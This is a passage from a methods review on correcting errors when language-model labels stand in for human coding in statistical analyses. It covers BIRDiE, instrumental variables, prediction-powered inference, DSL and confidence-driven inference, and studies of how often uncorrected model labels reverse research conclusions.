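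*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) introduced a method called BIRDiE, which relies on a different assumption. It supposes that, within a racial group and area, the outcome has nothing to do with a person's surname. The shares for Black residents (B) and White residents (W) must then satisfy

0.9B + 0.1W = 0.75

0.2B + 0.8W = 0.40

The solution is B = 80 percent and W = 30 percent, so the gap is 50 points, twice the estimate from weighting. Real data contain thousands of surnames and places, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model instead of solving two equations. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel 2026) explains that BIRDiE models race and the outcome jointly, so a person's outcome also helps to estimate their race.

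In a test on North Carolina voters, whose race is on file, BIRDiE removed about 80 percent of the bias. The researchers then used it on US tax data to estimate the racial gap in who claims the mortgage interest deduction, and found that differences in homeownership alone couldn't explain it.

Weighting assumes that people with the same surname and location have the same outcomes on average, whatever their race. *ℓBISG* (2026) describes BIRDiE's assumption as often more credible, but it can still fail. For instance, Vietnamese and Indian surnames might both indicate an Asian voter, while the two communities vote differently.

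The assumption is much harder to defend for case notes. It would mean that, once the researcher knows whether an event occurred, nothing else in the note is related to the patient's length of stay. This is almost certainly false, because patients who stay longer have longer notes.

### Using one measurement to correct another

A second measurement can show how noisy the first one is. Suppose a model scores the severity of each patient's illness. The true scores have a variance of 300 and random errors add 100, so the plug-in slope is 300/400, or 75 percent, of the true slope β. Now suppose she has a second score whose errors are unrelated to the first score's errors and to the outcome. Only the true severity makes the two scores move together, so their covariance is 300. She can then calculate

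slope = Cov(score₂, outcome) / Cov(score₂, score₁) = 300β/300 = β

The second score is called an *instrument* for the first.

Running the same model again won't produce a usable instrument. When Pipal and colleagues repeated the task of inferring race or gender from names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same label for all 200 names and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 99.5 percent of them. Qwen 2.5, a small open model, repeated all of its labels for 2,000 names. If the two scores are identical, the formula reduces to the plug-in slope, Cov(score₁, outcome)/Var(score₁). Making the output more random would make the runs differ, but a model that mislabels rashes because of how doctors describe them would make that error in both runs.

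Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the two models share half of their error variance, the covariance between their scores is 350, and the estimate recovers 86 percent of the slope.

Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, take the second score from a different document. They randomly split the set of documents into two halves and match each document in one half with the most similar one in the other. They score both documents with the model and use the match's score as the instrument. Similar documents should have similar true scores, while the random errors in their model scores should be unrelated.

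In Canen and Enamorado's simulations with 20,000 documents, very noisy scores and a true slope of −2, the typical error of their method was about 0.33. It rose to 1.43, hardly better than the plug-in estimate's 1.50, when the same random distortion affected the scoring of every document. The method can't remove an error shared across documents because they define the true score as the model's average score for a given text. It corrects only for variation around that average, and a model that repeats 99.5 percent of its labels varies little.

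They also reanalyzed 544,000 speeches from German state parliaments. Speeches on topics more typical of women received less applause, and the correction strengthened the coefficient from −0.100 to −0.138. Measurement error may explain the change, but matched speeches also tend to share a subject, and some subjects may get less applause for other reasons.

A second reanalysis, of Chinese companies' political risk, has a clearer problem. Canen and Enamorado lacked the original text, so they matched companies on topic-by-topic components of the risk index itself. A company whose index is too high therefore tends to be matched with one whose index is also high, which breaks their rule that matching must not depend on the errors.

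For yes/no labels, an instrument overcorrects because the error depends on the true value. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a true effect of five days would come out as 5/0.75, or 6.7 days. The plug-in estimate is 3.1 days, so the true effect lies between the two estimates, provided the labels' errors are unrelated to each other and to length of stay.

### Counting the choice of prompt and model

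Messing widens the confidence interval to account for variance from records, prompts and models. The researcher labels a pilot sample with every combination of several prompts and models, estimates each part of the variance, and includes all of it in the standard error.

The pilot also shows where extra labeling would help most. In one of Messing's tests, models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of judging model accounted for 44 percent of the variance, and the prompt's wording accounted for less than half a percent. Using three models and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much as the original reduced the standard error by only another 5 percent.

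In a test on comparisons of chatbot answers, the usual intervals covered the target value 78 percent of the time with 2,000 comparisons, while coverage for Messing's intervals stayed at or above 95 percent. But the target was the average result from all three models and five prompts, not the result from human voters. Averaging did raise agreement with those voters from 67.0 to 72.5 percent, so some of the models' errors canceled out.

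Errors that the models share don't cancel, so the wider interval can still have the wrong center. Messing says judging correctness requires outside ground truth. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) also recommends using several prompts and models to reduce variance, and using validation samples to address the remaining bias.

### How unequal the errors would have to be

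A researcher who can't defend an assumption about the errors can calculate how bad they would have to be to overturn her finding. In the first two-drug example, the model flagged 12 percent of patients on the new drug and 10 percent on the older one. If the true event rate were the same for both drugs, p, the observed gap would be

gap = (Se₁ − Se₀)p + (Sp₀ − Sp₁)(1 − p)

where 1 marks the new drug and 0 the older one. Suppose the sensitivity for the older drug is 0.80. The table shows what would produce the whole two-point gap if only one error rate differed between the drugs.

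| Specificity, older drug | True event rate implied | Specificity for the new drug that explains the gap | Sensitivity for the new drug that explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.7% | 0.929 | Impossible (above 1) |
| 0.98 | 10.3% | 0.958 | 0.995 |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 0.977 | 0.96 |

A difference in sensitivity would have to be at least 16 points, but a difference in specificity of just over 2 points would be enough, and less than 1 point would make the result statistically insignificant. Longer notes give a model more chances to produce false positives, so she should worry most about those and shouldn't put much trust in this finding.

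She can do the same for an extracted explanatory variable with Farahat's formula. If adverse events had no effect on length of stay, she would get an estimate of 3.1 days only if wrongly flagged patients stayed 7.9 days longer than other patients without an event. That is a much stricter condition, and she may have good reason to think it unlikely.

Better reporting could replace some of this guesswork. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026) notes that one team usually validates a medical extraction and another analyzes it, and that the checked records are rarely shared with the data. It proposes that the first team publish the summary statistics needed for a later correction, not just accuracy. In the two-drug example, these could be the sensitivity and specificity for each drug, which would let the researcher apply the Rogan–Gladen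 formula to each group without assuming equal error rates. But the first team could calculate them only if its checked records showed which drug each patient took. Voter files couldn't supply such figures for large and small donors.

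## The case for resting conclusions on human labels alone

If people have to label a random sample anyway, a researcher can analyze that sample and leave the model out. Her estimate is unbiased whatever errors the model makes. She also has no prompt to choose, so nobody can suspect her of trying several until one gave the answer she wanted. The drawback is a wider confidence interval. With 250 human labels per drug, the typical interval for the true 10-point gap ran from 2.5 to 17.5 points, and the best correction narrowed it to 4.1 to 15.9. Where a false discovery would do serious harm, the narrower interval may not justify the added complexity of the correction.

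### Twenty-one ways to use the same labels

The main evidence for this view comes from Baumann and colleagues, who compared 21 techniques on 37 social science labeling tasks. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a category was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Because people had already labeled every text, the team could reveal some of those labels, apply a technique, and compare its conclusion with the one from the full set of human labels.

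They chose the texts for people to label in three ways: at random, by the model's lowest stated confidence, or by a second model's predictions of where the labels were wrong. They then used the human labels in one of three ways:

- They analyzed the human labels alone.
- They replaced the model's labels on the checked texts and kept its labels on all the others, which gives an uncorrected mixture.
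- They corrected the estimate, using either DSL or a related method called *confidence-driven inference*.

That makes nine combinations, six of which use model labels. Each of those six has three versions, which differ in how the model is chosen: at random from 18 models, always GPT-4o, or whichever model agreed best with the human sample. This gives 18 techniques, plus the three that use human labels alone.

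Analyzing 100 human labels alone gave false positives for about 10 percent of the hypotheses with no true difference. Combining those labels with AI labels without statistical correction gave 30 to 38 percent, because 100 correct labels barely change a collection of thousands. Confidence-driven inference kept the rate near the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL lowered it to about the rate for human labels alone.

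However, the corrected analyses missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than the uncorrected mixtures did. With 1,000 labels, human labels alone did best overall. Baumann and colleagues average the false positive rate with the rate of missed or reversed effects, and this combined error rate was about 20 percent for human labels alone, against at least 31 percent for uncorrected labels. When they varied the significance threshold from 0.0001 to 0.4, human labels alone produced the fewest false positives for any given rate of missed or reversed effects.

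The method of choosing texts made little difference. Picking the best model for each task lowered the combined error rate by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. When researchers could get only a handful of human labels, adding a strong model's labels sometimes helped.

The 60-point figure comes from comparing the corrections with analyses that report effects too readily, not with human labels alone. Suppose the researcher has people check 100 notes per drug, and the model has sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 for both drugs.

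| Analysis | Chance of missing the true 10-point gap |
|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | Practically 0% |
| PPI with the best weight | 29% |
| Human labels alone | 62% |

Here the corrected analysis misses the difference between the drugs more often than the uncorrected analysis does, but less than half as often as an analysis of human labels alone. The uncorrected analysis does well only because the model's error rates are the same for both drugs. If both drugs had a true event rate of 20 percent and the model's specificity were three points lower for one of them, the uncorrected analysis would find a false difference more than 80 percent of the time.

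### Sending people the doubtful records

Confidence-driven inference performed much better in its developers' own tests. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, start by asking the model to label each text and then to state the probability that its label is correct. People check a first batch. A second model learns from that batch how large the labeling error tends to be at each level of stated confidence. The researcher then sets each remaining text's chance of being checked in proportion to

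√(predicted squared error)

so that people spend most of their time on texts where the label is likely to be wrong. She updates the second model after every 50 or 100 human labels.

Because the chances are unequal, the estimate has to allow for them. For an average, it is the mean over all texts of

λŶ + (R/π)(Y − λŶ)

This is DSL's corrected label with a weight λ on the model's label Ŷ. As before, π is the chance that a text is checked, and R is 1 for checked texts and 0 for the others. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the smallest estimated error.

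Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o's labels and 500 human labels, using intervals meant to have 90 percent coverage. They measured the gain in *effective sample size*. A gain of 30 percent means that 500 human labels combined with GPT-4o's were as accurate as 650 human labels alone. They compared the method with a correction that used a random sample and fixed λ at 1.

| Quantity estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random sample and λ = 1 | Coverage, model labels alone |
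|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and "our" on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "expert" and a headline's stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

In both politeness tasks, the simpler correction was less accurate than using the human labels alone. Confidence-driven inference differs from the simpler correction in both the choice of texts and the weight, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Since the choice of texts made little difference in Baumann and colleagues' results, the weight may account for much of the improvement.

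If the model's stated confidence is misleading, people will check the wrong texts, and the estimate can be worse than one based on the same number of human labels from randomly chosen texts. Setting the weight λ to zero removes the model's labels from the estimate, but the sample is still badly chosen.

### When model labels narrow an interval

Ludwig and colleagues ask why anyone who has a validation sample should bother with the model's labels, and answer with a condition on the variances. Let a be the share of all documents that get only a model label, and c the share that people check. V is the true value, V̂ the model label, Δ the error, and W the variable the researcher relates to V. Correcting with λ = 1 gives a more precise coefficient than human labels alone when

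[(1 − a)/a]·σ²(V̂W) + 2σ(V̂W)σ(ΔW) ≤ [(1 − c)/c]·[σ²(VW) − σ²(ΔW)]

where σ²(VW) is the variance of V multiplied by W, and so on. The left side is noise that the model labels add, and the right side is noise they remove.

For a single share, W drops out of the condition. If people check 5 percent of the older drug's notes and the rest get only a model label, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 1.52, so the model's labels help. If the labels were coin tosses, the errors would vary more than the true values, so the right side would be negative and the condition would fail.

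With many unchecked records, the condition comes down to whether the errors vary less than the truth. For yes/no labels, a variance formula from Song and colleagues turns this into a simple test. Unweighted PPI improves on human labels only if

P(event | flagged) − P(event | unflagged) > ½

The difference is 0.75 for the older drug. For an event that affects 2 percent of patients, it falls to 0.24, even though the model is just as sensitive and specific. With 250 checked notes, unweighted PPI would then raise the standard error from 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

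Choosing the best weight avoids this loss. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, express the variance of the resulting average in terms of the correlation ρ between label and truth:

variance = (σ²/n) × [1 − ρ²·N/(n + N)]

Here σ² is the variance of the true values, n the number of human labels and N the number of records with only a model label. The first factor is the variance from human labels alone. When N is much larger than n, the model's labels reduce that variance by a fraction of about ρ².

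| Correlation between label and truth | Fall in variance | What 250 human labels are worth | Interval narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 275 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 333 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 490 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,316 | 56% |

A moderately good model helps the researcher little. For yes/no labels, the correlation between the model's labels and the human labels also depends on how common the event is. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the correlation is 0.76 when half the patients have an event, 0.68 when 10 percent do, and 0.32 when 1 percent do. At 1 percent, adding the model's labels reduces the variance of the estimate by only a tenth.

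### The price of estimating the weight

The best weight depends on how closely the labels track the truth, which the researcher has to estimate from the same few human labels. The paper that introduced PPI++ promised intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but its proof holds only as the number of human labels grows large. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens in small samples. For normally distributed data and a practically unlimited supply of unchecked records, their result simplifies to

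variance with the model / variance without it = [m − (m − 2)ρ²] / (m − 1)

The model helps only when ρ exceeds 1/√(m − 2). Here m is n if the researcher estimates the weight and the average from the same n human labels, and n/2 if she uses cross-fitting, estimating the weight on one half of the labels and applying it to the other.

With 20 human labels, the correlation has to exceed 0.24, or 0.35 with cross-fitting. With 100 labels, it has to exceed only 0.10, or 0.14 with cross-fitting. The penalty for using a worthless model also shrinks, from 5 or 11 percent of the variance at 20 labels to 1 or 2 percent at 100. A researcher with 250 labels per drug can practically ignore it.

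Without cross-fitting, intervals from small samples can also be too narrow. The usual formula treats the estimated weight as if it were known exactly, so the interval always comes out narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on predictions from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. The correlation was 0.81, but with 20 true labels the intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals with better coverage.

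### The reply from defenders of correction

Defenders of correction point out that, in large samples, a method with a well-chosen weight should do no worse than human labels alone. Most tests support this, including Ludwig and colleagues' simulations with congressional bills. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to all possible answers instead of only its top answer. In three applications, two of which used GPT-5.4 nano, its intervals were shorter than those from human labels alone, and coverage stayed close to the intended level.

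Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, had more mixed results. They ran logistic regressions on four datasets with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, PPI had a lower error than expert labels alone, and DSL's error was usually lower still. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the team couldn't explain why. They used at least 200 expert labels throughout because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

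Rare categories and small subgroups are hard to study with human labels alone, as defenders of AI labels argue, but corrections based on the same human labels are limited by the same shortage of cases. If 2 percent of notes record an event, a random sample of 250 contains about five events, whether researchers analyze the sample directly or use it to correct the AI labels. In a simulation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a sample of 20 human labels contained only about three positive cases, and the estimate of the model's sensitivity was typically off by 30 percentage points. PPI doesn't require that estimate, but researchers using it must still measure the average error from a handful of cases.

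Chen and colleagues found that a model can add little when a category is rare. They planned a study of skin images in which 1.8 percent showed melanoma. To detect a one-point change in that share using human labels alone, they would need 1,334 labeled images. Their best image model ranked melanomas above other images fairly well, but using it with 10,000 unlabeled images reduced the number of labeled images needed only to 1,296.

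Using the model to decide which notes people read does help with rare events. In the earlier example, checking 250 notes (80 flagged and 170 unflagged) gave a standard error of just under 0.6 points. A random sample would need about 600 human labels to match that. The defenders' argument about rare categories is much stronger when the model flags a good share of the true cases and the researcher samples more heavily from the flagged notes.

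A researcher can sample small subgroups more heavily without a model if she already knows who belongs to them. Suppose 5 percent of patients are over 85. A random sample of 250 notes per drug would include only about 12 from this group, so an estimated event rate of 25 percent would have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. A good correction using the model's labels might reduce that to about 10 points. Having people read more notes from older patients would make both estimates more precise.

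### Why the theory and the simulations disagree

The large-sample guarantee is compatible with the results of Baumann and colleagues, because many of their tests differ from the situation the theory describes.

The theoretical gain requires many texts that people haven't labeled, but Baumann and colleagues included any dataset in which people labeled no more than 70 percent of the texts. One dataset on attitudes to climate change has 1,793 texts. After people label 1,000, only 793 remain, so a model whose labels have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth reduces the variance by 22 percent instead of 49 percent.

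Many of the categories were also rare. The team turned every task into yes/no questions, including one task with 48 survey topics and another with 26 emotions. A typical survey topic would appear in about 2 of 100 labeled answers, which then have to be split between two groups. With so few examples, the correction software sometimes failed. The team then tried other settings for DSL until one worked, and set the model's weight to zero for confidence-driven inference. The 18 models also included some very small ones, whose labels are often only weakly related to the truth.

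Baumann and colleagues also counted whether a result was significant, whereas the theory is about the variance of an estimate. They treated a hypothesis as having no effect whenever the full human-labeled dataset showed no significant difference, so some small real effects were counted as absent. This may partly explain why human labels alone had a false positive rate of about 10 percent instead of 5. For example, if a full set of 489 essays gives an estimate 1.5 standard errors from zero, a random 100 of them will give a significant result about 8 percent of the time.

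The two-drug study is closer to the situation in the theory, with thousands of unchecked notes and a common outcome. If the researcher has 250 human labels per drug and a model that misses half the new drug's events, she has a 91 percent chance of detecting the 10-point gap when she uses the labels to correct the model-based estimate, and a 74 percent chance when she uses the labels alone. For a rare category in a few hundred texts, the correction would help her little, and human labels alone would be simpler and safer.

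### Choosing the sample size

A researcher can estimate before the study how many human labels each approach needs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference D between two groups at the usual significance level, Chen and colleagues derive a number per group of about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²(1 − ρ₁²) + σ₀²(1 − ρ₀²)] / D²

Setting both correlations to zero gives the number for human labels alone. For yes/no labels, she can calculate each correlation from the sensitivity, the event rate p and the share q that the model flags:

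ρ = p(Se − q) / √[p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)]

In the two-drug example, the correlations are 0.75 and 0.53. Detecting the 10-point gap takes about 290 human labels per drug without the model and about 175 with it. Detecting a gap half that size takes roughly four times as many labels in both cases. The researcher needs a small pilot sample to estimate the correlations, and if those estimates are too high, she will label too few notes.

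The formula assumes plenty of unlabeled records. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 20 unlabeled records per human label. In one of their case studies, which had fewer, they planned a comparison of alpha and beta pancreas cells that could detect a 10-point change in the gap between the two types' shares. Using human labels alone, they would need to label 785 cells. Adding 500 unlabeled cells reduced this number to 740 with predictions based only on the cell's donor (ρ² = 0.14), and to 306 with predictions based on the activity of 20 genes (ρ² = 0.98).

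With unlimited unlabeled cells, a ρ² of 0.98 would cut the number of human labels required to about 16. But the study needs information from 785 cells in total, so even perfect predictions for 500 would leave 285 for people to label. With 2,000 unlabeled cells, the full formula gives about 25 human labels, though it is least reliable for samples that small.

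## How often uncorrected model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

Whether human labels are worth their cost depends on how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion without them. They can't determine this from theory, because errors in model labels can leave a finding intact, reverse it, or have an effect in between. Several teams have measured it, either by analyzing the same documents with both human and model labels or by switching models and prompts to see whether the conclusion changed.

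### Wrong conclusions across 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues ran the largest test. They measured what happens when a researcher relies on model labels alone, and also compared the 21 techniques for using human labels. Their 37 tasks came from 21 published datasets of tweets, news articles, party manifestos, survey answers and other texts. They had 18 models label about 145,000 texts, with five to seven prompts per task, which gave 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions.

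A conclusion counted as wrong if human and model labels led to different results on whether a difference was significant or on its direction. The table shows some of the results. The number in a Llama model's name is how many billions of parameters (adjustable values) it has.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Combined error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
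| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The combined rate is the average of a model's error rates on two kinds of hypotheses, not the share of all hypotheses it got wrong. GPT-4o's error rate was 26 percent where human labels showed no difference and 36 percent where they did, so its share of wrong conclusions would lie between those figures for any mix of such hypotheses. If half of the tested differences were real, about a third of its significant results would be false or point the wrong way.

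The false positives are the most worrying result. Nondifferential errors, which occur at the same rates in each group, add few false positives beyond those expected by chance, so GPT-4o's false positive rate of 26 percent suggests that its error rates often differed between the groups. On several tasks, some models' labels also led to more wrong conclusions than labels flipped at random to the same accuracy.

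Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real effect with the right sign, the estimated size was off by about 40 percent on average. Only 2.7 percent of these estimates came within 10 percent of the value from human labels.

Error rates varied much more between tasks than between good models. For GPT-4o, some of the combined rates were:

| Task | Combined error rate |
|---|---|
| Detecting humor | 2% |
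| Topic of a bill in Congress | 7% |
| Politeness of Wikipedia comments | 18% |
| Issue named in a survey answer | 21% |
| Detecting misinformation | 39% |
| Detecting fake news | 47% |
| Political ideology of a news article | 49% |

Some models exceeded 65 percent on the hardest tasks. A few of these tasks require judgments that may not be possible from the text alone, such as whether a news story is fake, so a more skilled reader might not do much better.

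Accurate labels could still lead to many wrong conclusions. On one task with student essays, Baumann and colleagues found cases where half the conclusions were wrong even though the labels had an F1 score of 0.93. The F1 score measures accuracy by combining precision and sensitivity, and its maximum is 1. Larger models made fewer errors, but the improvement shrank as size increased. Llama's combined error rate fell by 14 percentage points between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and by only 5 more between 8 and 70 billion.

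### How much comes from close calls

Many of the wrong conclusions concern differences of borderline statistical significance. A difference usually counts as significant if its *p-value*, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no true one, is below 0.05. When human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels showed a significant difference nearly 70 percent of the time.

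Near the threshold for statistical significance, even mild labeling errors can change the conclusion. Suppose the true adverse event rates are 20 percent for the older drug and 21.75 percent for the new one, with 5,000 notes for each. Perfect labels would typically give a p-value of 0.03. A model with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for both drugs would shrink the gap from 1.75 percentage points to 1.3 and raise the p-value to about 0.10. This would count as a missed effect, although the two estimates of the gap differ by less than half a percentage point.

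Baumann and colleagues tested whether the coefficients from model and human labels differed significantly from each other. They did in 58 to 66 percent of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the rest, the two estimates were statistically indistinguishable but fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Excluding these cases would lower the error rate of the best models from about a third to about a fifth. But the coefficients also differed significantly in 21 to 28 percent of the correct conclusions, so the count of wrong conclusions misses many estimates with the right sign but the wrong size.

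Conclusions drawn from human labels are also uncertain, because even perfect labels come from a limited sample of texts. To allow for this, the team estimated the probability that each effect was real and redrew the "true" answers 1,000 times. GPT-4o's false positive rate rose by about 12 percentage points, but its rate of missed and reversed effects fell, so the combined rate changed little.

The choice of hypotheses and texts could bias the result in either direction. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword, such as "economy", and many researchers wouldn't build a study around such a comparison. The team also removed texts on which the human annotators disagreed, so the remaining texts were probably easier for the models. The one-in-three figure is therefore a rough average for models from 2024 and 2025 on social science tasks. A wrong conclusion is much less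 likely in a study of a large difference on a clear-cut task, and probably more likely in a study of a small difference in political ideology.

A very small p-value protects against false positives less than it seems to, because when labeling errors differ between the groups being compared, a large dataset can make a false difference highly significant. Baumann and colleagues found false positives even among results with p-values far below the significance threshold.

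### Choosing the answer first

A dishonest researcher could try many models and prompts and report only the combination that gave the result she wanted. Baumann and colleagues looked for hypotheses on which at least one of their combinations would have worked:

| Desired result | Possible with any of the 18 models | Possible with the 7 best models |
|---|---|---|
| A significant difference where human labels show none | 94% | 70% |
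| No significant difference where human labels show one | 98% | 68% |

With all 18 models, a researcher could also have reversed 68 percent of the real differences.

These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Seven models with five prompts each make 35 combinations, and 35 independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one false positive 83 percent of the time. Attempts have also become much cheaper. Running GPT-4o and its smaller version on the whole collection with several prompts cost the team about $520, while paying new teams of people to relabel the texts until one gave the desired answer would be far too expensive. A paper that reported only the combination that gave the desired answer would look normal, since it would name a respectable model and a sensible prompt.

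The usual defense is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data. This works less well here, because researchers can try many prompts on existing models before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register a prompt and then run it on the first suitable model released afterward. They tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on two questions with known answers. One was what share of peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (it should be zero), and the other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days (about half the time).

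Configurations that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next in 74 percent of cases for the reviews and 73 percent for the diets. In a preregistered trial, six of the seven configurations that had given a false result on the previous model did not give one on the new model, Grok 4.20.

The diet result is weaker evidence than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a configuration as successful if the model chose the second day for at least 53 percent of 100 people. A model choosing at random would reach that threshold 31 percent of the time, so a configuration that succeeded by luck would fail on the next model about 69 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent they observed. The reviews provide a better test because every "AI" label there is an error. Waiting for the next model protects only against deliberate tuning, since the new model's own errors may differ between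 groups.

### Equally accurate models, different findings

An honest researcher still has to pick a model, and the choice can matter even among models with good test scores, because they often give different answers to the same question. Yang and Wang, who also ran the simulation with three imaginary annotators, compared models on two standard tests, MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Models that scored above 60 percent still disagreed with each other on 16 to 38 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32 percent of the GPQA questions.

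The models disagreed often, but less than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated. Two models that each answered 70 percent of the questions correctly, with unrelated errors, would disagree on at least 42 percent of them. The models seem to share many of their mistakes, so agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right.

Yang and Wang then reanalyzed two published studies with labels from eight models. In the first, Kim and colleagues had tested a literacy program on 5,494 first and second graders in 30 American schools. Trained people scored the children's argumentative essays, and the program raised scores on the social studies essays, with an effect size of 0.44. With the models' scores, the effect was always positive and significant but smaller, from 0.19 to 0.35.

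Random scoring errors explain part of the shrinkage. Effect sizes are normally measured in standard deviations, so random errors shrink them by spreading the scores out. If a model's scores correlate at 0.65 with the human scores and its errors are random, the expected effect is 0.65 times the human effect of 0.44, or 0.29. Gemma 3 27B had that correlation and gave 0.35, the largest effect of any model. Gpt-oss-120B had the highest correlation, 0.73, which implies an effect of 0.32, but its estimate was lower than Gemma's. A researcher who chose the model that agreed best with people would not have got the effect closest to the human one.

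The second study's finding was less robust to the choice of model. Rozenas and Stukal studied economic news on Russia's largest state-owned television network. Using labels from crowd workers, they found that the news linked Russian officials to good developments more often than to bad ones, by about 24 percentage points. Labels from some models, including both sizes of gpt-oss, reproduced this result, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it.

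Gemma and gpt-oss-120B disagreed on half of the news items, as often as two coin tosses would. Both models are capable enough to understand a short news item, so they probably interpreted the question differently. Whether an item credits officials with a development often depends on what it implies, and a more detailed codebook might have made the models agree more often.

Models may also be biased in different directions on the same task. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a leniency bias, which can make online content look safer than it is, and a neutrality bias, which can make public opinion look less polarized than it is. Switching models halfway through a project could then create a trend in the labels that isn't in the texts.

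### Stock returns and bills in Congress

Ludwig and colleagues had five models label 2019 news headlines about some 6,000 companies as positive, negative or neutral. They gave each model nine prompts, which differed in the answer format, the role assigned to the model (such as "expert in finance") and whether they asked it to think carefully. They then regressed each company's later stock returns on the labels.

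The middle 90 percent of the coefficients on "positive" ran from −2.5 to 0.08 for one-day returns and from −1.6 to 1.2 for ten-day returns. The same headlines could therefore suggest either that stocks rose after good news or that they fell. Nobody had labeled the headlines by hand, so the experiment can't show which combination was closest to the truth.

The regression probably exaggerates the instability. Besides the label, it included the model's rating of how important the news was and the interaction between the two. The coefficient on "positive" therefore describes good news of zero importance, which hardly exists. If two models use the importance scale differently, this coefficient can change a lot even when they label the same headlines positive.

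The team's second experiment used a simpler regression and gave steadier results. Four models labeled the topics of 10,000 bills, and the team related each topic to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's ideology and the chamber where the bill started. Some of the estimates, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Median estimate | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Public lands bills, Senate vs. House | 3.2 | 2.5 to 3.6 |
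| Health bills, Democrats vs. others | 1.4 | 0.3 to 1.6 |
| Defense bills, Senate vs. House | −0.6 | −1.9 to −0.3 |
| Government operations bills, Democrats vs. others | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.3 |

The range clearly crossed zero only in the last of these, which was also the only such case among all 15 comparisons the team reported. If the models were right on average, a researcher would usually have found the right direction, but her estimate of the size could have been several times too large or too small. The largest difference in the table also varied the least relative to its size.

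### Why studies disagree about prompts

Three studies of prompts measured different things, so their results are compatible even though they look contradictory. Asirvatham and colleagues reworded one prompt 100 ways and found that GPT's ratings mostly stayed highly correlated. Baumann and colleagues found that prompts explained less than 1 percent of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. Ludwig and colleagues found that estimates changed with the model and the prompt.

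Asirvatham and colleagues measured whether the labels changed, and a few changed labels can reverse a small difference. In the first two-drug example, the model flagged 600 of 5,000 notes for the new drug and 500 of 5,000 for the older one. Suppose a reworded prompt makes the model stricter about long notes, so that it drops 150 of the new drug's 600 flags and changes nothing else. The labels from the two prompts match on 98.5 percent of the notes and have a correlation of 0.92, but the gap between the drugs goes from +2 percentage points to −1.

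Baumann and colleagues tested whether certain kinds of prompt led to wrong conclusions more often. They used a regression to predict wrong conclusions from the task, the model, the F1 score, whether a significant difference was found, the distance from the significance threshold, whether the prompt included examples, and whether the prompt was detailed. Together, these factors explained 15 percent of the variation, and the two prompt features accounted for about 0.1 percent of that explained variation.

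This is little evidence about the effect of wording, because the regression didn't distinguish between paraphrases of the same prompt. Two paraphrases could lead to wrong conclusions equally often but about different hypotheses, so a researcher's answer would depend on which one they used. The regression also held the F1 score constant, so it left out any benefit a prompt has from making the labels more accurate. That benefit can be large, since the best and worst prompts for the same task and model differed by more than 10 points of F1 on average.

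Ludwig and colleagues measured the final estimates, which are what a study's readers care about. But they pooled results across models, some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the spread in those estimates doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

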